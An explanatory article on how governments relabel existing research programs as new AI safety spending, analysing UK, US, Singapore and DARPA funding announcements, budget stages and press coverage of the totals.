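# Rebadging existing AI research programs as safety spending

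## What rebadging is and how public research money is labeled

In the 2020s governments began to announce money for AI safety, or work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some of that money pays for research that was already under way in cybersecurity, robotics, software verification or ethics. An agency rebadges such a program when it labels the program as safety research and presents the program's budget as new investment in safety. Rebadging makes it hard to tell whether public spending on AI safety is growing, and by how much.

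Suppose a research agency spends 10 million a year on a cybersecurity program. Its grantees look for flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, some of which now uses machine learning. The agency renames the program "trustworthy AI" without changing the grantees, the grants or the amounts. A minister later announces 10 million for AI safety. The minister can defend this claim, because a flaw in a hospital's software can hurt patients and the agency does spend 10 million on finding such flaws. But most people who hear it will assume that safety research has 10 million more than it had the year before, even though its funding has not increased.

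### Four kinds of money behind one headline

The minister could have used the same words in different circumstances. Parliament might have raised the agency's budget to pay for a new group of safety researchers. The agency might have paid for that group by closing a materials laboratory. Or the group and its money might be real, but the minister had already announced them in the spring.

| Behind "10 million for AI safety" | Agency's yearly budget | Safety research |
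|---|---|---|
| New money | Rises from 100 to 110 million | Gains 10 million |
| Money moved from other work | Stays at 100 million | Gains 10 million, while other research loses 10 million |
| A continuing program under a new name | Stays at 100 million | Gains nothing |
| A re-announcement | Stays where the earlier announcement put it | Gains nothing beyond the earlier promise |

A continuing program here means one that had funding, awards or an open call before the announcement. A package can mix several of these kinds, as a UK package from June 2023 did.

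The US AI Safety Institute's work was new, but its initial funding came out of other science. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, would launch it by "reprogramming" up to $10 million of base research funds. Protect Democracy's guide for congressional staff defines reprogramming as a shift of funds within an account. In 2024, NIST's own research funding also fell from $890 million to $857 million, leaving up to $43 million less for the rest of its laboratory work.

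Whether money is new also depends on what it is compared with. In August 2019 the UK government announced an extra £1.8 billion of capital funding for the National Health Service. When the statistics regulator asked about it, Svenson (2019), in *NHS Funding*, replied for the health department that all of it was "new" money because the capital budget had risen by that amount. The Health Foundation, a research charity, looked at the roughly £1 billion that the service could spend that year and found it both new and not new, because the Treasury was allowing more spending than it had planned a week earlier, but much of the sum reversed cuts that hospitals had just made to their plans at the government's request. The two accounts are consistent, since the department compared the money with the old spending limit and the hospitals compared it with their old plans. For research programs, it is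 more useful to apply the stricter baseline and count money as new only if it exceeds what the same activities were already due to receive.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Regulatory guidance* (2020) asks departments, when announcing funding, to make clear whether a body is getting money it "did not have access to previously (in any capacity)" or money reallocated from existing resources, and to identify any money they have already announced.

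Continuing programs make up most of a research funder's budget in any one year. UKRI (2022), the UK's main public research funder, put existing, in-flight or already announced activity at 95% of its budget for 2022-23, falling to 53% by 2024-25. It explained that research almost always needs commitments longer than a year, and that institutes typically run on cycles of five years or more. A minister who wanted to announce something in 2022 could therefore use the 5% left for new activity or redescribe activity in the other 95%.

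### From request to spending

A public budget passes through several stages, and accurate figures from different stages can differ a good deal. In the United States, the President first sends Congress a request. *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), published by GAO, the government's auditor, defines the request as a proposed plan and the starting point for congressional action. Congress then passes appropriation acts, which give an agency budget authority. The Congressional Budget Office explains budget authority as the amount of money available to an agency for a specific purpose. The agency incurs an obligation when it signs a contract or awards a grant, and an outlay occurs when the government pays out the cash. The federal fiscal year begins on October 1, so fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025.

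In a hypothetical program, an agency requests $10 million and Congress appropriates $8 million. The agency awards $7 million in three-year grants before its authority to commit the money expires, and universities draw down $2 million in the first twelve months. A press officer could accurately report any of these four figures as the program's funding for the year.

Budget stages for different years also overlap. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST had three budgets in progress in June 2026: a fiscal 2026 spending plan under review, a 2027 budget before Congress and a 2028 request in preparation. In November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, negotiators had still not settled the 2027 levels, and the stopgap law then in force was due to expire on December 11. Any American figure for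 2027 was therefore still a proposal, including the request for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives CAISI's 2026 appropriation as up to $10 million and its 2027 request as $27 million, with an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. A headline of $27 million would describe the request accurately, but only about $16 million of it would be new money, if Congress agrees.

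Official tables list actual, enacted and requested figures side by side, which invites comparison between them. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research across agencies, lists AI research at $3,122 million actual for fiscal 2023, $2,978 million enacted for 2024 and $3,316 million requested for 2025. The 2025 request is 11% above the 2024 enacted figure but only 6% above the 2023 actual figure. In NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), "actual" means final budget authority, not cash spent. The supplement shows all computing research falling from an estimated $11.6 billion in 2025 to a proposed $7.8 billion in 2026. NITRD gives two reasons for the fall. The administration is seeking savings, and actual and estimated investments tend to run higher than requests, so part of the fall comes from comparing an estimate with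 a request.

Rebadging can go unnoticed in such a table. If last year's actuals list the invented program under cybersecurity and this year's request lists it under AI safety, a reader who follows only the safety row will see 10 million added.

### Annual figures and multi-year totals

If the agency had funded its cybersecurity program for five years at a time, the minister could have announced 50 million, possibly after two of those years had already passed.

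A headline total can also count the same increase more than once. When the UK's Department for Education announced a £14 billion package for schools, the Office for Statistics Regulation examined how the total was calculated. Spending was to exceed its 2019/20 level by £2.6 billion in the first year, £4.8 billion in the second and £7.1 billion in the third, and the department had added the three together. Because all three increases are measured from 2019/20, the first year's £2.6 billion is counted three times. By the third year, the annual budget would be £7.1 billion higher, about half the headline figure. The regulator was satisfied that the department had explained this in its published material, but warned that people who saw only the headline might expect £14 billion a year.

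Some totals also include others. In a letter to House appropriators published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories note that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for its ongoing AI research and measurement work, of which $10 million was for CAISI. All three figures are correct, but adding the $55 million to the $10 million counts CAISI's funding twice.

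### Who attaches the label

At least four people, usually working in different places, can change how a piece of research is labeled, including the applicant and the program manager. The applicant writes the proposal's title and abstract, and will tend to use the vocabulary of the call. The program manager names the call, which is how the word "trustworthy" came to be used for cybersecurity research. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace as an agency-wide investment, separate from artificial intelligence.

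The budget office then sorts programs into categories. The US has no single research budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, research money arrives through nine of the twelve regular appropriations bills, and the Service builds its own total from activities "characterized as R&D". For computing research, NITRD tells agencies to report each activity under the category most specific to it. Research on security weaknesses unique to AI belongs under AI, while AI that supports cybersecurity research belongs under cybersecurity. A project on attacks against an AI intrusion detector could plausibly go under either, and the agency decides. The wording of the categories also changes. The definitions that agencies used to compile the fiscal 2026 figures describe AI research as "responsible research" that includes "ensuring safety and security". In the supplement that NITRD published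 from those figures, the corresponding phrase is "AI security and resilience".

The press office comes last and needs one phrase and one number. By then several people may have handled the label, and the press officer may not know that the program is nine years old. The Office for Statistics Regulation counts interviews and social media posts as public funding statements. It accepts that some formats have little room for detail, but expects the clarifying information to be made public as soon as possible afterwards.

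### Why "safety" and "trustworthy" stretch

People who rebadge research as safety work don't have to stretch the meaning of "safety" very far. *Risk of What?* (2025) recounts how system safety engineers worked for decades to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. Governments and researchers now press for a wider meaning in AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting at Bletchley Park, said that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. It proposed defining it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological and economic harms. The summit itself concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and left bias and misinformation to other forums. An official could therefore cite the same document for either the broad definition or the narrower agenda.

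Scholars also disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus in practice on what makes a topic AI safety. They argue for counting any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, including work on bias and privacy. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts the term to unintended harm, though it notes that influential reports often use "safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI. Because its grantees worry about attackers, the invented cybersecurity program falls outside this narrower definition, though it meets the UK government's.

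Several older fields could plausibly be called AI safety research, and each had researchers and grants before governments took up the phrase. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2009 survey of anomaly detection, a 2018 study of algorithmic bias and 2019 work on robustness, all earlier than the Bletchley summit. A robust model keeps working when its inputs change, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. Security research keeps attackers from using a system to cause harm. Verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, and the *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security lists it with robustness and fairness. Explainability helps people see why a model produced an output and so predict when it will go wrong. Fairness research deals with harm from discrimination.

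"Trustworthy" is even looser, since it can cover any quality that would make a person willing to rely on a machine. NITRD uses "trustworthiness" in its definition of cybersecurity research and "trust" in its definition of research on high-capability computing.

### The definition

Identifying rebadging doesn't require settling those boundary disputes. Rebadging occurs when work continues substantially unchanged and someone presents its funding as additional investment in safety. A new heading alone is relabeling, a broader term for any change in the name under which an agency describes or counts a program. NITRD's change of wording was relabeling. The launch of the US AI Safety Institute was not rebadging, because the $10 million paid for work that NIST had not been doing, even though the money came from elsewhere in its budget. Deciding how much change counts as substantial is harder and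 needs a separate test.

Spending is also not rebadged if whoever reports it is open about which money is older. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Its analysts say in a note that the loan predates the center's current name and had a narrower purpose, and they explain why they count it anyway, so a reader of the note would not mistake the loan for a new commitment. If an announcement mixes old and new money, the definition applies only to the old part. For example, if the invented program had grown from 10 million to 12 million and the minister had announced 12 million of new safety funding, 10 million would be rebadged and 2 million would be new.

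Rebadging does not require intent to mislead. A minister may believe the money is new, and an agency may retitle a program because its grantees have begun to study machine learning. Showing deception requires separate evidence, such as a memo showing that an official knew the program was old and chose to call its money new.

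## Announcements that combine old, new and unrelated work in one safety figure

Governments often announce several research programs at once because a minister has one speech to give. The press office puts whatever is ready under one title and adds up the amounts. The resulting umbrella initiative can include new money, continuing programs, re-announcements and work unrelated to its title.

An outsider can separate the old, new and unrelated work only if someone publishes amounts for the individual items. British officials did so for most of two packages, in June 2023 and October 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a campaign in 2018 but gave only a total.

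### The £54 million package of June 2023

On 14 June 2023 Chloe Smith, then the UK's technology secretary, announced £54 million for AI research in a speech at London Tech Week. The notes to the accompanying government press release, *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, list how the money was divided.

| Item | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton | £31m | What responsible and trustworthy AI is, how to build it and how it affects society |
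| 42 feasibility studies in businesses | £2m | Tools for assessing AI systems |
| Two fellowships for leading researchers | £8m | Machine learning with uses in drug and food design; AI for healthcare imaging |
| 13 university grants | £13m | Uses of AI that help the UK reach net zero |

The consortium and the feasibility studies fit the title. They come to £33 million, or 61% of the total.

The net-zero grants clearly don't fit, because they pay universities to apply AI to climate and energy problems rather than to research trustworthy AI. The University of Exeter received £1.7 million for software to help plan new woodland, the University of Surrey £1.4 million for research on biogas production, and Aberystwyth University about £500,000 for work on breeding miscanthus, a fuel crop. The government lists every grant with its amount, and the 13 grants add up to £13.5 million, so the figure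 for this item is sound.

The fellowships are harder to classify. Michael Bronstein's is for a mathematical framework for machine learning on graphs and other geometric structures. Alison Noble's is for AI that shares decisions with clinicians who read medical images, and it includes research on ethics and on explaining the system's decisions. The government gives a single figure of £8 million for both. Counting half of that as trustworthy AI would raise the share that fits the title to 69%, and counting all of it would raise it to 76%. The remaining 24% is the net-zero money, which doesn't fit any reasonable reading of the title.

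The word "secure" fits much less of the package than "trustworthy" does. *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, the research funder UKRI's own version of the announcement, mentions security in describing only one item, the £2 million for feasibility studies, which is under 4% of the total. Those studies were to produce tools for assessing AI on fairness, transparency, safety, "privacy and security" and several other qualities.

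Officials used more accurate descriptions a few lines further down. They wrote in a summary under the title that the £54 million would support the AI and data science workforce as well as trustworthy and secure AI, and in the opening paragraph they called it an investment in universities' "cutting edge" AI work. Either phrase would have covered all four items. Smith also tied the total to safety, telling UKRI that the safe and responsible development of AI was a government priority and that the announcement was "a substantial investment in that mission". Smith then said that the government was "also" supporting the net-zero projects, so a careful reader of the whole statement could have worked out that the climate work was separate.

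The package also left out money that fit its title. According to UKRI, the most successful of the 42 feasibility studies would share another £19 million to develop their tools. Adding that to the £33 million gives £52 million, which is close to the headline figure and would all have fit the title. Officials may have left out the £19 million because they had not yet chosen the recipients.

How much of the £54 million was new is a separate question. UKRI paid for it from its Technology Missions Fund and its Turing AI World Leading Researcher Fellowships scheme. An award from an existing fund is new to the university that wins it, though the fund may be no larger than before. UKRI had announced the fellowship scheme's first five fellows in 2021, and it openly mentioned them in the new announcement. Even so, the £8 million for fellowships comes closer to rebadging than anything else in the package,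 because officials presented the latest awards from an older scheme as part of a new investment in secure and trustworthy AI.

Some of that £8 million may also have been announced before. In March 2023 the government announced £46 million for Turing AI Fellowships. In the June press release, officials wrote that the new commitments "follow" that £46 million, which suggests separate money, but they didn't say whether the £46 million included the £8 million.

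A similar doubt applies to the largest item, the £31 million for the consortium. UKRI had earlier funded a program on a similar subject, called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. If the consortium took over work that UKRI was already due to fund, part of the £31 million would be continuing money, though some could still be new. The UKRI and government announcements don't settle this, because neither mentions the earlier program and both describe the consortium as creating something.

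The Science Media Centre, which arranges briefings for reporters, held one on the package and described it in *UKRI announce over £50 million to develop trustworthy and secure AI*. The four speakers it names included Noble and the consortium's leader, Gopal Ramchurn. Reporters also heard about two initiatives that aren't among the government's four items: the Digital Good Network, which studies how digital technologies can work for people and society, and a joint program of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. The Centre's summary doesn't mention the net-zero projects, which account for nearly a quarter of the money. A reporter who relied on the briefing would have had no reason to doubt that all of the "over £50 million" was for trustworthy and secure AI.

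### DARPA's AI Next campaign

DARPA announced its AI Next campaign on September 7, 2018, before governments used "AI safety" as a funding heading. It described the campaign as a "multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs" (DARPA, 2018). The agency's director, Steven Walker, described it as a way to turn computers from specialized tools into partners in solving problems. Machine learning at the time needed large amounts of training data and came with few guarantees about performance. DARPA wanted systems that could recognize a new situation and adapt to it.

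Two of the five areas DARPA listed would now count as AI safety or security: making AI systems more robust and reliable, and making machine learning more secure and resilient. Another combined explainability with common-sense reasoning and new algorithms. The other two were reducing the power and data that AI needs, and automating Pentagon business processes such as vetting people for security clearances. DARPA wrote only that these areas "may" be part of the campaign, and it gave no amount for any of them, so nobody can calculate from the announcement how much of the $2 billion went to robustness.

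DARPA disclosed that the total included both new and existing programs in the same sentence that gave the figure. It also said that one "key component" of the campaign, a series of 18-month feasibility projects called Artificial Intelligence Exploration, had first been announced two months earlier, in July. But it didn't publish the split between new and existing work. The campaign could have added about $500 million if existing programs accounted for $1.5 billion, or $1.8 billion if they accounted for $200 million. The announcement also doesn't give the number of years the total covers, so readers can't calculate an annual figure.

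DARPA also seems to have chosen which existing programs to include. In September 2018 it was running more than 20 programs to advance AI and more than 60 others that applied it in some way, for purposes from sharing radio bandwidth to patching software. Yet *AI Next*, a later DARPA summary page, describes the campaign as "some 50 new and existing programs". If DARPA counted programs the same way both times, it must have left out at least 30 of the more than 80 already running. Including more of them would have produced a larger total without any change in what DARPA was doing.

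The trade press reported the disclosure accurately. *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative*, in Defense One, opened with a $2 billion campaign but explained in its third paragraph that the funds would go to new and existing programs. Readers who stopped before that paragraph could have taken the full $2 billion for new spending. The article also named three existing programs that DARPA's press release had not: Communicating with Computers, Explainable Artificial Intelligence, and a program on machine learning for radio signals.

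DARPA announced AI Next as a campaign for the next generation of AI and never called its $2 billion total a safety investment, so it did not rebadge anything as safety work here. An analyst who now cited AI Next as $2 billion for robust AI would be the one rebadging it. DARPA has since marked the campaign as complete.

### The UK package of October 2026

The British government published a much fuller breakdown when the chancellor, John Healey, announced a group of AI measures on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists them under separate headings, "AI Security" and "Homegrown capability". The four security items come to £415 million. Six other items with fixed amounts come to £206 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), for a total of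 £621 million. EconoTimes calculated that total itself and noted that the government had not presented it as the total for the package.

| Item | Amount | Evidence that the money is new |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Security** | **£415m** | |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A new initiative; the origin of the money is unclear |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | "Additional" money for a continuing program |
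| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | A new center; the origin of the money is unclear |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | A new project; the origin of the money is unclear |
| **Other items** | **£206m** | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | "Additional" money for a continuing program |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60m | Undetermined |
| Local partnerships with mayors | £30m | Undetermined |
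| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years | "Extra", according to Reuters |
| Chip design academy | £18m | A new academy; the origin of the money is unclear |
| AI challenge prize | £15m | Undetermined |

Two further measures don't fit into the sum. One is £10 million a year, with no end date, for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. The other is an AI cyber security center in Manchester, for which the government gave no amount.

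The security items make up about two-thirds of the £621 million, but they cover several kinds of security. The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The two cyber projects mostly use AI to find weaknesses in other software and defend it. NITRD, the American coordinating program, would class such research as cybersecurity, not AI. The biosecurity laboratory, at £100 million, will apply AI to detecting biological threats. The other £65 million of the biosecurity money is for surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens, and HM Treasury doesn't mention AI when describing it.

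The institute's £120 million, 19% of the itemized sum, is therefore the starting point for estimating how much the package gives to making AI systems themselves safe. Most of the £415 million could count as safety spending if the term also covers defenses against attacks and diseases that AI might make more likely. The government's broad 2023 definition of AI safety would support including them. HM Treasury justified the heading by referring to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", which includes threats that don't involve AI.

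The Sovereign AI Fund, by contrast, exists to invest in British AI companies. In November 2026 it invested in Agon, which makes autonomous defense systems (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026). The investment may help British security, but it pays for more capable AI, not research on making AI safe. The Treasury had kept the fund out of its AI Security heading.

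OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the package's biosecurity laboratory support worth up to £200 million between them. EconoTimes reports that this consists of computing and model credits, model access and technical help, with no cash grants. Adding it to the government's £165 million would make the biosecurity initiative look more than twice as large, without any more public spending.

### Which of the October money is new

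The Treasury's best evidence that the money is new is that it called the funding for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Fund "additional". Both already had budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, a report on the government's 2025 spending plans, puts the earlier allocations at £240 million for the institute and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, set up that unit in November 2025. If "additional" means on top of those allocations, the institute's £120 million is new money in the strict sense and raises its committed funding by half, to £360 million.

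That is the natural reading, but it isn't certain. As with the health service's capital funding in 2019, whether the money is new depends on the baseline, and DSIT could be moving the £120 million from other work.

Including the £23 million that Reuters called "extra" for the AI Economics Institute, the items described as additions total £203 million, a third of the £621 million. The other £418 million is harder to classify. Much of it goes to new bodies, but a new body can be funded with existing money, as the US AI Safety Institute was at first. Based on the wording of the October statement, the government could be funding the National Cyber Shield from a raised budget, an existing cyber budget or both.

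HM Treasury wrote in *Budget 2026* (2026) that "all policy at this Budget is fully funded over the forecast". This means that the government's overall plans for taxes and borrowing allow for the cost of its policies. A program that a department pays for by cutting another is also fully funded, so to classify the £418 million, an analyst would need to compare each department's spending limit before and after the Budget and find out what the department had already planned to spend on the same work.

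Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported two more items from budget day: a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. The first is close to the center of AI safety on almost any definition. The second could well belong to a continuing program, because in June 2025 DSIT took over a Government Cyber Directorate responsible for the cyber resilience of public services. Koopman's report does not settle whether it does.

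### How news reports lost the breakdown

The Treasury's list of 24 October gave no total, so reporters worked out their own or took one from officials, and most settled on about £600 million. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026), a Reuters story posted on a Texas radio station's site, describes the whole sum as security funding in its headline. Its first sentence qualifies this, describing the money as "largely geared towards" defense against health and security threats from AI. The story then lists nearly every item, including the chip academy and the money for mayors, so people who read on have enough information to correct the headline.

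A Sky News story from a few hours later, which Black Country Radio headlined *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security threats*, shares several sentences with the Reuters version but drops the word "largely". It opens with the UK spending £600 million "to defend the public" against AI threats. The chip academy, the company fund and the prize for AI solutions to public policy problems appear only in a list at the very end, described as "included in the £600m". The Sky figure is about 45% too high compared with the £415 million under the Treasury's security heading.

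Other reporters handled the same statement better. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) gave both the cyber defence amount and the package total in its headline, then separated the cyber money from the money for chips, start-ups and jobs. EconoTimes used the £415 million as its headline figure. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described the plans as an expansion of AI safety funding and mentioned only the security side, but it printed no overall total. Its readers therefore weren't given an inflated safety figure, though they didn't learn that the government was also funding chip design.

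By Wednesday the total had grown to more than £700 million, and reporters described it differently. In Koopman's headline, Healey was betting £700 million on AI "to boost British tech firms", though the first sentence also named AI safety. Chapman (2026), in *UK Budget 2026*, for a defense trade publication, described "British AI security" as boosted by new data center plans and a £700 million package. Each headline describes one part of the spending but gives the total for all of it. A researcher collecting press figures for safety spending would have found £700 million in one publication and nothing in the other.

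The two totals also overlap. Koopman wrote that much of the package had been previewed before Wednesday. Adding the £40 million unit and the £24 million for public services to Saturday's £621 million gives £685 million, and two years of the £10 million for research on jobs would bring it to £705 million. The government may have counted differently, but most of Wednesday's package was clearly already in Saturday's. Anyone who recorded £600 million on 24 October and £700 million on 28 October as separate investments would have a total of £1.3 billion.

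### From a list of programs to one number

Officials can build a figure like these in a few ordinary steps, whose effects compound. The invented agency from earlier has a cybersecurity program that is several years old and costs 10 million a year. To prepare a speech, its press office first selects the programs to count. It starts with the cybersecurity program, then adds a new group that will study whether AI systems behave differently when someone is testing them, at 4 million a year, and a new project that uses AI to predict crop yields, at 6 million a year.

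An accurate title for the package would be "AI safety, cybersecurity and agriculture", but the government announces it as "AI safety" because that is what the minister's audience wants to hear about. All three programs have five-year budgets, so the press office turns 20 million a year into 100 million. It puts that total in the title and first sentence, and lists the programs in the notes at the end. A reporter with room for one line writes that the government will spend 100 million on AI safety, although the only new safety research in the package is the testing group, at 4 million a year.

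| Component | Five-year total | Fits the title? | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on AI testing | 20 million | Yes | Yes |
| Software security program | 50 million | Yes, on a broad definition | No |
| Crop prediction | 30 million | No | Yes |

The cybersecurity program and the crop project both inflate the figure, but only the cybersecurity program is rebadged. The crop project is new money for unrelated work, and a reader can tell it is unrelated from its description, as with the woodland and biogas grants of June 2023. The cybersecurity program is harder to spot because its description fits the title. A reader may need earlier announcements or budget documents to find out that the agency was already funding it.

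An analyst should remove the crop project from any count of safety spending. The cybersecurity program can stay in a count of the agency's safety spending if the analyst defines safety broadly and includes the program in earlier years too, but it shouldn't be counted as part of any increase in that spending.

A safety figure can include funding for existing programs that mostly serve other purposes. The £8 million of Turing fellowships came from an older scheme and went mostly to research on other subjects. The October 2026 money for the Sovereign AI Fund also went to an existing program with another purpose, but the Treasury called it additional and listed it separately from AI security. It was described as safety money only in headlines that gave the whole package one label.

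## Existing centers renamed or designated as safety institutes

Governments can put a safety label on a whole organization as well as on a program. Starting in 2023, several governments announced AI safety institutes. A government can set one up with new staff and a new budget, or it can give the title to a center it already funds.

A ministry can designate an existing center as a safety institute with little more than a notice. The ministry gives the center a second title and adds safety research to its tasks, while the center keeps its host, staff and grant. Lists of safety institutes and their budgets can then be misleading, because they may include the center's full grant under the year of the designation, even if the government awarded it earlier and mostly for other research.

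### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

Josephine Teo, then Singapore's minister for communications and information, launched the Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022. The National Research Foundation and IMDA, the government agency for digital industries and media, funded it with S$50 million. According to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), the center would lead the country's research on "trust technologies". Teo singled out tools that let people analyze data while keeping it private, and tools that help verify and explain how AI systems perform.

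Safety was a small part of the plan. In a footnote to the announcement, IMDA listed safety as one of seven concerns of trust technologies, along with privacy, accountability, identity, integrity, fairness and compliance. The Digital Trust Centre's website lists four research areas: drawing insights from sensitive data, evaluating digital products, computing across distributed systems, and verifying digital identities. Only the evaluation work, which includes AI fairness, comes close to what a safety institute does. The grant also had to pay for turning research into products, a place where businesses could experiment with sharing data, and training 100 researchers.

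On 22 May 2024 IMDA designated the Digital Trust Center at Nanyang Technological University as Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The university's one-sentence notice, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), uses "designated" in the headline but "established" in the text, so anyone who saw only the text could reasonably have thought that Singapore had created a new organization.

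The Singapore government committed S$50 million to the center in 2022, and the grant began on 1 October of that year. OpenGov Asia's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million to Bolster Digital Trust Capabilities* describes the money as an investment over five years, an average of S$10 million a year. A yearly tally of public safety funding that lists the full S$50 million under 2024 would therefore have the wrong date and too large an amount for any single year. If the five years began with the grant, about a third of them had passed by the designation, and at an even rate of spending the center had about S$33 million left.

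Even the S$33 million wasn't all for AI safety, since the center still lists privacy, identity and data sharing among its subjects. Neither IMDA nor the center divides the grant by subject in these descriptions, so the safety share is unclear.

The designation doesn't seem to have brought the center more money. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* covers testing that the institute did after May 2024, but the only grant it names is the one from 2022. This doesn't prove there was no later funding. IMDA is the lead government agency for the institute and shares the technical work, and it could pay for tests out of its own budget without adding to the center's grant.

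The center's work did change after the designation. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists research areas added with the title, including methods for testing AI models and practices for designing them safely. The institute has since worked with its Canadian counterpart on whether AI models give consistent judgments across languages, and with South Korea's on whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. It also studies emotional dependence on AI. Singapore therefore probably does more safety research than before. If the 2022 grant pays for all of this research, the center has moved money from other work, and total research funding is unchanged.

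Singapore's officials never presented the grant as a new safety investment in these documents, so they did not rebadge it. The center and the institute both give the start date beside the amount. Someone who copies the amount without the date makes the grant look like a new safety investment.

### The UK's £100 million taskforce

The British institute grew out of a taskforce with a wider job. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies train on huge amounts of data and people use for many tasks.

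The taskforce's original purpose was largely to help the country build and use foundation models. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* said the taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" and so create openings for British firms. Officials expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They also mentioned safety throughout. Donelan said the greatest capability the country could develop was in making these systems safe and reliable, because the public and businesses would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

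Within eight weeks, the emphasis had shifted toward safety. In June, ministers appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce and made safety research a key focus for the months before the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* mentions the £100 million again but dates the commitment to April, so it does not present the money as a further sum.

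On 7 September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told both houses that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). They still described the £100 million as money to help the UK "adopt the next generation of safe AI", and the taskforce's staff still had to strengthen British AI capability and find uses for AI in the public sector.

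In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the change in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and wrote that with the initial £100 million the UK was providing "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". According to the same document, the institute would take over the taskforce's safety research and model evaluations, while the department kept the work on public sector uses and British AI capability. So the department counted the whole £100 million as safety funding, even though two of the taskforce's functions did not pass to the institute.

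This is only partly a case of rebadging. The taskforce was a few months old, and its work had changed a lot since April because Hogarth had built a research team that became the core of the institute. The money spent on that team was clearly safety spending. But the department didn't say how much of the £100 million had gone, or would go, to the other two functions, and that part was money for AI adoption and capability under a safety heading.

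The claim to lead the world may still be true. The American institute got up to $10 million the following year, and a tenth of the British £100 million would have exceeded that. A full ranking would also need to include safety research outside the institutes, such as university grants.

### What the British institute has received since

In 2023 the department promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024-25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money, but it didn't give the amount. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. This annual rate can't be compared directly with the £100 million in start-up money, which had no stated period, so the difference doesn't show that the government cut the budget by a third.

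It is also unclear how much of the £240 million in the government's 2025 spending plans is new money. The total comes to £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four. If £66 million a year is also what the department promised in 2023, then £42 million of the total would be new over three years, and none of it would be new over four. The extra £120 million that HM Treasury announced in October 2026 would be in addition to the £240 million.

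The institute also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing equipment in the UK's AI Research Resource and exascale supercomputing program. The department set up the AI Research Resource for AI researchers in general and pays for it separately. Counting the equipment as safety spending would make the institute's spending look more than twenty times its annual budget.

Computer Weekly reports that the new government under Andy Burnham has decided to disband DSIT, the institute's parent department, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is starting up. Future accounts may therefore list the institute's money under another department, even if the institute itself has not changed.

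### Dropping "safety" from the name

In 2025 two governments did the opposite and removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, attack computer systems or commit fraud. The letter includes no budget figures.

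Much of this work was already in the institute's plans. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put weapons and cybercrime first among the areas for early evaluations, and wrote that both safety and security were in scope. It also planned to evaluate biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. The institute's remit narrowed when it was renamed, at least on paper. Kyle wrote that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and launched a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

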